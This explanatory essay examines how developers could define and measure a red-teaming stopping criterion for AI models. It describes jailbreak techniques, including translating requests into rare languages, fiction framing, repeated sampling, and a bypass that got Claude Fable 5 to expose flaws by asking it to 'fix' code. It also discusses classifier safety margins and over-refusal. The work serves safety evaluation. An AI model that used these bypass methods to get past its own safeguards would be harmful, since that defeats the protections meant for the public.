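# Red-teaming AI models until ordinary users cannot break them: what the stopping criterion means and how it could be measured

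## What does it mean to red-team a model until ordinary users cannot break it?

Red-teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's knowledge, to find failures before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which an independent group plays the enemy. Computer security borrowed the term, and AI developers later adopted it. Testers send an AI model requests to try to get output that its developer meant to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon.

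One proposal for making AI models safe turns red-teaming into a loop. Testers attack the model, the developer fixes what they find, and they repeat this until ordinary users can no longer break the model. The developer then declares the work finished, so this condition is the loop's stopping criterion. An ordinary user here is a person with normal access, no special skill in attacking AI systems, and limited time and money. Whether a developer can simply check that the criterion has been met depends mostly on what "can no longer" means.

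### Jailbreaks, safeguards and the deployed system

People in the field use "red-teaming" loosely. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) applies the term to any structured exploration of a new system's risks by people or AI systems. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and concluded that basic questions about the term's meaning remained open. They warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes AI practice from a security perspective for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models. The loop needs only the narrow sense of the word, in which people try to make a system fail and someone counts how often they succeed.

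The usual way to make a model fail is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful requests to eight models that anyone can download, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller models had a rise of about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three larger models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the reworked prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The automatic grader made more errors than its designers wanted, so these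 figures are approximate.

Good behaviour on plain requests therefore does not show that a model resists attack, so a developer has to measure the two separately. The benchmark also simulates only a limited attacker, who sends a single prompt using known techniques and never follows up. Real users can rephrase and try again many times.

A model on its own has only its training to restrain it, but the product people use often has other protections too. The term "safeguards" covers all of them: the model's trained refusals, classifiers (separate AI systems that block requests or answers they judge harmful), monitoring, and account controls. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tested them on one version of Claude. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the prompts got through without classifiers and 4.4% got through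 with them. How well Claude withstood those prompts therefore depends on whether the classifiers are included.

Other layers of defense are further removed from the model. Anthropic pays rewards to people who report universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and keeps a set of rapid responses ready. These measures work after someone has found a break, so testing the model alone doesn't cover them. Anthropic also lets some users, whom it vets by hand, work without the classifiers, so two customers can face quite different systems. When a developer publishes a model for download, the outer layers are lost because, as Maple and colleagues note, nobody can centrally patch the copies.

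In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude from their work at Microsoft that an attack that succeeds on a model may fail against the finished product, and that a team that tests only the model will miss weaknesses in the software around it. The phrase "until ordinary users cannot break it" should therefore refer to the deployed system, since that is what they use.

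Safeguards that block harmful requests also block some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers resisted attack well but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. A developer could meet the stopping criterion at once by making the model refuse everything, so a result about breaks means little without the over-refusal rate.

### The loop, step by step

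In each round of red-teaming, the developer freezes a version of the system and testers attack it. For every successful attack, they record the request, the answer, and a grader's judgment that the answer was harmful. The developer then retrains the model on those records, or adds a filter that catches similar requests, and returns the new version to the testers. The process stops when the testers find nothing, or too little to matter.

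Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran an early version of this loop on a classifier for offensive messages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that a reader would find offensive but the classifier would pass as safe. Workers could score up to five points in a round, with two tries at each point. After every round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it. The average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6, as expected if retraining made the classifier harder to fool.

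The researchers then made one change, having the classifier judge replies within a conversation instead of standalone messages, and the average score went back up to 2.89. Workers had found that they could use the context to suggest something offensive without writing an offensive sentence. Three rounds of fixing had made the classifier harder to fool on standalone messages, but much of that gain did not carry over to conversations. Even on standalone messages, the average score never fell to zero. The study ended after a planned number of rounds and had no stopping criterion of the kind discussed here.

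Surge AI, a company that supplies human labellers to AI developers, stated a stopping criterion around the time of ChatGPT's release. In its account, a red team finds examples where a model fails, the developer retrains the model on them, and they repeat this until finding failures is "close to impossible". The writer does not say for whom. He admits that he often needs hours to find one such example, while the company's own labellers went on finding them for a client, so the end point was already near for him but not for them.

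That client was Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that wanted a language model to continue stories without anyone in them getting hurt. Scott Alexander's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022) retells the plan. Redwood would train a model on action stories, have people label its continuations as violent or not, and train a classifier on the labels. It would then pay people to find thousands of violent passages that the classifier rated as safe, and retrain on those. After that, the AI might be "impossible to break", and the last step was to test it thoroughly to find out. The testers still broke it, though more slowly than before. Alexander is half joking, but the last step is the difficult one. A thorough test can find a way to break the model, but it is much less clear what test could show that none exists.

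Practitioners who run such loops tend to promise less. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe "break-fix cycles" as repeated rounds of attack and repair that continue until a system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used these cycles on its Phi-3 models. They add that a repair can introduce new weaknesses and that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". Their goal is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

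### Four things "cannot" might mean

Someone who says that users cannot break a system may be making any of these claims:

- This red team found no break.
- No user has broken the system so far.
- No user will break it.
- No user could break it.

Only the claim about the red team describes something a developer has fully observed. The stopping criterion, read naturally, is one of the other claims. Developers infer it from a clean result (a test in which the testers observed no break), and that inference can fail at several points.

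A red team has limited people, time and ideas, while a popular product has far more users, some of whom will try things that no tester thought of. The developer doesn't see everything those users do. It learns of a break if the user reports it, monitoring catches it, or the jailbreak turns up in public, so "no user has broken it" usually means that the developer knows of no user who has. Even if no user has broken the system so far, that is weak evidence about next month, when new techniques may be circulating and the system may have changed. A prediction that no user will break the system can also come true for reasons unrelated to its strength, such as nobody caring enough to try.

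Two tests Anthropic ran on its classifiers illustrate the gap. In the first, it gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would draw detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened an updated version, which refused fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

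The public demo does not refute the earlier result, because the conditions were different. The version and the questions had changed, and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer had counted, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also did not patch the classifiers during the demo, though it could have in normal operation. But the two tests involved broadly similar amounts of effort and had opposite results. If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it would have reported a clean result for the same system.

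"No user could break it" is the strongest of the four claims, and it is probably false for present systems. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though finding them is taking experts longer for some models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a proof that if a language model gives an output any probability above zero, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Neither finding shows that ordinary users can break these systems, because AISI's testers are experts and the proof doesn't establish that an ordinary user could find the prompt. But the findings do show that a developer who waits for literal impossibility will never stop red-teaming, and that "could" needs limits on skill and effort before anyone can test the claim.

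Careful testers report only what they observed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some systems "resist the jailbreak families we tested". This statement doesn't cover other jailbreaks or what users will do, so it is too weak to serve as a stopping criterion.

### The form of a testable claim

What the loop needs is a claim that goes beyond the test and that evidence could still contradict. It can take this form, with seven blanks:

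*When an attacker of type [attacker] spends at most [effort] on [system version], the probability of [event] is below [probability]. The developer holds this with [confidence], and it is good for [period of validity].*

Part of this is already common practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each of their operations by the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. System, actor and impact correspond to the version, the attacker and the event. Their scheme reasonably omits effort, probability, confidence and time, since it is meant to describe flaws that a team has found, but a claim that flaws are absent or rare needs all four.

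The version matters because, as OpenAI points out, testing an early model without its safeguards may reveal what the model can do but not where the planned safeguards have gaps. The period of validity matters because red-teaming captures risks at one moment, a limit OpenAI also lists. The event matters because the number of people who broke a system depends on what counts as a break. In the demo of Anthropic's classifiers, by Anthropic's count, 339 people got past the first question and four got past the eighth. Hundreds of people broke the system if one detailed answer to one forbidden question is enough, but only one did, or two with a borderline case, if a break has to be a universal jailbreak.

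Here is the form filled in for Heron, an invented chatbot.

| Blank | Filling |
|---|---|
| System version | Heron 2.1 in its web app, with the classifiers and account rules in force on 1 March |
| Event | A correct, detailed answer to at least one of twenty agreed questions about making chemical weapons, as two chemists judge it |
| Attacker | An adult with a free account and no experience of attacking AI systems |
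| Effort allowed | Three hours, spread over at most a week, and $20 |
| Probability | Below 1 in 500 for each person who tries |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Period of validity | 90 days, or until the model, the classifiers or the account rules change |

The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 500 or worse, a test like the developer's would produce a result this good at most one time in twenty. The claim is about each person's chance of success, so it is weaker than "no user will break it". If 100,000 such people tried, nearly 200 could succeed even if the claim were true. Testing Heron cannot determine whether that is tolerable, which depends on what those people would get.

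A developer can also make the claim easy to satisfy by counting only an event that almost never happens, assuming an attacker who gives up after ten minutes, or covering a period that ends next week. The developer therefore has to fix and publish these choices before testing starts. Even then, some decisions will have to be made afterwards. Anthropic had defined a universal jailbreak before its demo, but it still had to decide how to treat a participant whose jailbreak needed parts of the last answer fed in by hand.

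## What counts as breaking a model?

In June 2026, a dispute between the US government and Anthropic took one of the most capable AI models off the market for more than two weeks. The dispute was partly about what counts as a break. Officials thought a reported jailbreak was serious enough to justify an order under export-control law, while Anthropic thought it was minor.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

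On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to prevent users from accessing the model's full ability to find and exploit software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, soon got past those classifiers. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review their report. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she found that Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review some code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repairs could show an attacker where the flaws are. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And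 Future Fable #3*, Moussouris adds that some of the flaws were publicly known and that the researchers had planted the others.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House on 11 June. Officials including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on Politico's reporting. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

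David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, published the administration's account a day later. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that keep Fable's users from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Sacks says Amodei refused. By his account, the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks denied any link with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. He also accused the company of contradicting itself, since it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He found it "difficult to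 fathom" how Anthropic could say that a jailbreak that let people use such a weapon was not serious (New Kerala, 2026).

A senior White House official described the order as a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of having used the same jailbreak, though Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* notes that the evidence is unclear. Anthropic replied that nobody in the White House had raised Chinese access during the talks. Outsiders could not assess this part of the government's case because, as Just Security pointed out, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review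 had taken place and that none was necessary.

Anthropic disputed both the severity and the evidence. On 12 June, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen Fable find were minor and already known (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the end of the month, reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

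Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. This increase in false positives supports Moussouris's prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against her other claim, that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, although it covers only the specific technique and not variations on it. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

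### Bypass, harm and uplift

The two sides disagreed about some of the facts and about what counts as a break. The Amazon researchers broke Fable if a break is any output the safeguards were supposed to block, but not if only a universal jailbreak counts. Anthropic itself calls their technique a bypass, but says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by 30 June. Groups such as FAR.AI set their own thresholds for "universal", though, and the UK's AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours.

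Anthropic's main defense used a different test, uplift, which is how much an output adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. By this test the Amazon researchers did not break Fable, because they got it to do what freely available models do without a jailbreak.

A good argument for measuring uplift is that attackers will use whatever tool is easiest, so preventing one model from doing what all the others do mostly inconveniences defenders. For example, after the fix to Fable, when the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The fix closed a bypass, but it probably changed little about what an attacker could get.

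But Anthropic compared the models only on the flaws in Amazon's report. Weaker models may match Fable on easy flaws and fall far behind on hard ones, so the comparison does not show what the same technique would have gotten from Fable on more difficult code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's description fits that, but a few known and planted flaws are weak evidence for so general a claim. The government's case is strongest here, because Sacks was worried about the barrier between Fable and Mythos. If a simple rewording gets through a barrier, that is a reason to distrust it, whatever the researchers found on the other side.

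About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, but they defended Fable on different grounds from Anthropic. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", whereas Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. If the signatories are right, even a complete failure of Fable's safeguards would matter fairly little. Anthropic's claim implies that such a failure would matter a great deal, and the company's defense is that it had not happened.

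Counting every bypass as a break can make a safer system look easier to break. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A user who bypasses only this margin gets something that the classifiers normally block but that is very unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic says that all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind. Widening the margin makes the system safer, but it also creates more harmless outputs for users to extract, each of which would count as a break.

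However, a developer that ignores such bypasses can say that whatever leaked was within the margin, unless it has published beforehand what it intends to block. Anthropic published a detailed list for Fable after the model's return. The list classifies fixing simple flaws as benign and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. The classifiers allow some low-risk requests and block many others. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic wants the classifiers to block it.

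By that list, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was of little concern, but the exploit code looks like something the classifiers should have stopped, even if every other model could write it. Moussouris's account makes this less clear. She describes the researchers turning Fable's output by hand into scripts for testing the repairs, so whether the code was an exploit or a test depends partly on who is describing it.

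### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Together with the list, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

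- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks that it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Graders may raise that level, for instance if the developer cannot quickly fix the jailbreak, but may not lower it. Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is automatically rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

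Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, even though the model behaves the same way, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

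A developer could therefore pass a test it would have failed a year earlier, without improving its safeguards, because its competitors had released better tools. If all developers rate their jailbreaks against one another's models, one careless release lowers the ratings for everyone. Comparing against other models is reasonable for estimating the additional harm from a particular jailbreak, but it is a poor measure of how well safeguards resist attack. In the claim about Heron, the invented chatbot, the definition of the event would have to include the tools used for comparison and their date.

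The scale would not have settled the argument over Fable, because the rating depends on a judgment about capability gain, which the two sides disagreed about. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are sound, the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't matter. If an official had given the technique even a small positive score for capability gain, it would also have picked up points on other axes, because the prompt takes almost no skill and the press has since described it, although the researchers needed manual work to turn the answers into scripts.

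Anthropic's draft also leaves open who scores jailbreaks. The company plans to use the scale to calibrate its own responses, so in practice it would be rating jailbreaks of its own products, and it has a commercial interest in low ratings. The rule against lowering a provisional level offers little protection if the company initially underrates capability gain.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would give the job to two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and rate it on how many kinds of request it works for, whether it holds up in long conversations and autonomous work, how dangerous the output is, and how many people can obtain it. Capabilities already available elsewhere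 count for less under this proposal too, so the government would have to make the same judgment about uplift.

It might not look like a neutral judge either. During the dispute over Fable, an unnamed official complained to Axios that Anthropic had picked a reviewer whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". CAISI tested Fable's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

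Even with a trusted scorer, a developer would have to choose the level at which a jailbreak counts as a break and adapt the scale for use in a stopping criterion. Ease of weaponization and discoverability largely describe how much skill and effort an attacker needs, which a claim like the one about Heron already specifies. For example, a jailbreak that an ordinary user finds within the three hours allowed is not hard to find. The developer would therefore define a break by the remaining criteria, capability gain and breadth.

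### Answers that only look harmful

Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks on the Amazon report. A large red-teaming exercise can produce thousands of apparent breaks, too many to study that closely, so testers usually rely on automatic graders. Different graders can give very different results for the same attack.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small, freely downloadable models, with 50 harmful requests each, and graded the results in three ways. The crudest grader counted an answer as a break if it contained no stock phrases of refusal. The second was a classifier trained on human judgments. The third was a language model instructed to check whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. One jailbreak put each request into four less common languages, which gave it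 four tries per request. Attack success rate here means the share of requests, not of single answers, on which a grader counted the attack as successful. For this jailbreak, it was 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model.

The researchers then read the 50 answers selected for one of the models. In 31 of them, the model had merely translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but is no use to an attacker.

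The experiment shows that the choice of grader can move the same attack from first place to last, but not that the language model was right and the others too lenient. For another jailbreak, which wrapped requests in fiction, the classifier found no breaks and the language model found 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the language model against human judgments in this setting, so its 2.7% cannot be treated as the true rate.

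Using several graders helps, but evaluators must then choose how many have to agree. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, using a list of 7,826 harmful requests. One grader scored answers during the attacks. Five models from different companies then judged every answer it had flagged, and Franco counted a break only if at least four agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged answers, depending on the target and the attack. Across all flagged answers, the most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% and the strictest 20.0%. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed 99–100% of the answers it judged, and Franco thinks this meant a single judge effectively decided the vote.

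Because Franco kept every judge's verdict, readers can see how the rates change with the number of votes required. These figures cover the two attacks that he ran in full against all three models:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
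| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough, but much better if all five have to agree. Franco also used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so its results are not directly comparable with the others, even in the rows that put it last. The judges decided whether an answer was harmful, not whether it gave an attacker any uplift. Some of these confirmed breaks would presumably not count if uplift were also required.

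Graders can also miss breaks. About a fifth of the answers that Franco's judges confirmed as breaks open with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and most of those he read closely went on to supply what the attacker wanted. A grader who read only the first lines would score them as safe. The five judges could not correct such errors by the first grader because they were not given the answers it had marked safe.

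A tester may also reword a harmful request until it is harmless, in which case answering it is not a failure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of monitors for Google's models, therefore counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the monitor and a grader judges the answer harmful in light of the original request. This definition would exclude many of the harmless answers that phrase matching counts as successes.

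Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of grading errors. If *a* is the true share of harmful answers, *t* is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

*reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)*.

The formula implies that when breaks become very rare, as they must before the red-teaming loop can end, most reported breaks will be false alarms. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and that the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The reported rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and roughly eleven of every twelve flagged answers will be false alarms. Further improvements to the model will leave the reported rate at about 1%, so a developer who waited for this grader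 to report zero would probably never stop.

People can catch false alarms by checking every flagged answer, because few answers should be flagged near the end of the loop. Missed breaks are harder to find because they are among the far more numerous answers that the grader passed. Before trusting a clean result, the developer needs to have people read a sample of those passed answers in full to estimate how many breaks the grader misses.

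### Why attack success rates are seldom comparable

A developer running the loop will want to know whether the latest version is harder to break than the last one, and customers will want to know whether it is harder to break than a competitor's. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue that comparing attack success rates often proves nothing. Both rates have to estimate the same quantity, and each test has to measure it accurately. They found jailbreak researchers making a mistake equivalent to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

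In one study, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. With their own method, they drew 392 answers for each request, picked the most promising one and counted the request as a success if that answer was harmful. The rival method got one answer per request. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% when *p* is 1% and *K* is 392. Much of the difference between the methods could therefore have come from the number of tries.

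Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a request. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model that had ranked among the safest in an earlier study. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks add little to repeating the request.

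Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with a different set of requests. Their language-model grader found no breaks when a Llama 2 model answered each of 50 plain requests once. When the model answered each request 100 times, the grader found at least one break for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at 42%. Llama 2 is small and old by the standards of 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about current products, but ordinary users of any product can also repeat a request. The claim about Heron concerns a person with three hours, so a developer cannot use the break rate per answer as the probability in that claim.

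The requests also have to be ones that a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests from the earlier study and found that some asked how to use adult dating apps successfully or how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. A model that helps with the other nine may look unsafe when it is just useful, and a developer who trained it to refuse them would lower the attack success rate but increase over-refusal.

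Franco's results show how much refusals can affect a comparison. In the two attacks that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 gave some answer to 91.0% of the attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. With the stronger of those attacks, Franco confirmed breaks in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Among the attempts that drew an answer, the rates were almost the same, at 10.1% and 9.7%. For someone worried about dangerous answers, a refusal is a success, so Fable 5's lower overall rate is an advantage. But that rate doesn't show that Fable 5 is harder to break when it answers. Since all the requests were harmful, the study also cannot show how often Fable 5 refuses harmless users.

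A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same grader scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each produce harmful answers half the time, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader mislabels safe answers as harmful more often on one system than on the other, the reported rates can be 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case where graders often mistook one kind of safe answer from an older Claude model for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare with other models. Retraining can change how a model words its refusals, so the grader's errors could also change between two rounds of the loop. To compare rounds, the developer needs to keep the requests, attackers, number of tries and grader the same, and check the grader's errors on each version separately.

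Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. One confirmed break is enough to show that something needs fixing, whatever the success rate. But a developer needs a valid rate to claim that breaks have become rare enough to stop red-teaming.

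## Who is an ordinary user?

A break rate always applies to a particular kind of attacker. Experts at the UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, so a developer who stops red-teaming once ordinary users fail is relying on everyone else being less able to break the system than those experts. In the claim about Heron, the invented chatbot, the attacker was an adult with a free account, no experience of attacking AI systems, three hours and $20. That description fits both a chemistry teacher and someone who dropped chemistry at fourteen, and it leaves open whether either of them may look up a jailbreak online.

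A developer can tighten the definition by splitting it into parts and fixing each one before the test. Here is Heron's attacker again, with more of the parts filled in:

| Part | What the developer has to fix | Heron's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI systems | Past experience of red-teaming or jailbreaking | None, though the person has used chatbots |
| Subject expertise | Training in the field of the forbidden questions | School chemistry |
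| Time | Hours, and the period they may be spread over | Three hours within a week |
| Money | Spending on accounts and tools | $20 |
| Persistence | Whether the person may give up early | Keeps trying for all three hours |
| Tools | Permitted websites, software and AI systems | Not yet settled |
| Access | Type of account and interface | Free account in the web app |

Time and persistence need separate rows because someone with three hours may lose interest after twenty minutes. Skill with AI systems also differs from subject expertise. Skill with AI systems helps a person get an answer out of the model, while subject expertise helps them ask for a missing step and notice when the answer is wrong.

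All of these parts describe what people bring to the test or the conditions they work under, not how well they do. If the definition depended on results, it would be circular, because a developer could dismiss anyone who broke the model as too skilled to be ordinary. The company Gray Swan, which tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public jailbreaking contests since September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who simply had a talent for it. Before his first attempt, a questionnaire about experience would probably have classed him as an ordinary user. If a product's users include people like him, the claim that ordinary users cannot break the model should cover them too.

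### How Common Criteria scores an attacker

Computer security has a standard way to turn descriptions of attackers into numbers. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security products, such as smartcards, so that governments and companies can rely on the certificates. *CEM:2022* (2022) is the manual evaluators use to rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access and equipment it requires. They add up the points to get the "attack potential" an attacker would need. The Swedish defence agency FMV lists the five categories of attack potential as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

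The lowest grade of expertise is "layman", which scores zero. The industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) gives the ends of the range for four of the factors:

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

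Suppose Heron's attacker finds a jailbreak with three hours of work spread over several days. The attack scores 1 for time, 0 for expertise, 0 for knowledge because the attacker used only public information, and 0 for access because anyone can open a free account. The total is 1 before equipment, and a web browser should add little or nothing. If the same jailbreak had taken a team of several experts more than six months, it would score 19 for time and 8 for expertise, for a total of 27.

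The evaluators are experts. They look for vulnerabilities, and when it is unclear who could exploit one, they score the attack potential it would require. At one of the stricter levels of testing, the product must resist attackers of Moderate potential, so it fails if the evaluators find a vulnerability that someone with less than High potential could exploit. If exploiting a vulnerability takes High potential or more, they report it as a "residual vulnerability" and it doesn't cause a failure.

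A developer could use expert red-teamers in the same way. If an expert breaks Heron with a request that anyone might have typed in the first hour, that casts doubt on the claim that ordinary users can't break it, even though no ordinary user took part. An attack that required weeks of work and a background in machine learning doesn't refute the claim. Someone still has to judge how hard the attack would have been to find for a person who didn't already know it, and experts are often poor judges of what beginners find difficult.

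Adding up the points also hides whether an ordinary person could carry out the attack. On these figures, a layman who spends more than six months scores 19, while several experts who spend less than a week score 9. Ranking the layman as the more formidable attacker may be reasonable for a smartcard, but for a claim about ordinary users, the developer should report the factors separately and set a limit on each.

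### The legal test for child-resistant packaging

Common Criteria evaluators infer what a layman could do, whereas US law on child-resistant packaging relies on tests in which children try to open the packages. The law covers many household poisons and medicines, including most packages that hold more than a gram of acetaminophen (paracetamol). The full test procedure is in title 16, section 1700.20 of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

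Testers begin with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. Thirty percent are 42–44 months old, 40% are 45–48 months and 30% are 49–51 months, with similar numbers of boys and girls in each age band. No more than 20% of the children may come from any one site, and no tester may work with more than 30% of them.

The children work in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester hands each child an identical package, asks the child to try to open it, and allows five minutes. Children may bang the package, pry at it, and talk to and watch each other, but they may not try the other child's package. The tester must not offer a reward or present the test as a game or a race. If a child gets bored or frustrated, the tester encourages the child to keep going.

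If either child has not opened their package after five minutes, the tester opens another one once, at normal speed, in full view of both children and without explaining how it works. If either child has not yet tried using their teeth, the tester tells both children that they may. The children then get five more minutes.

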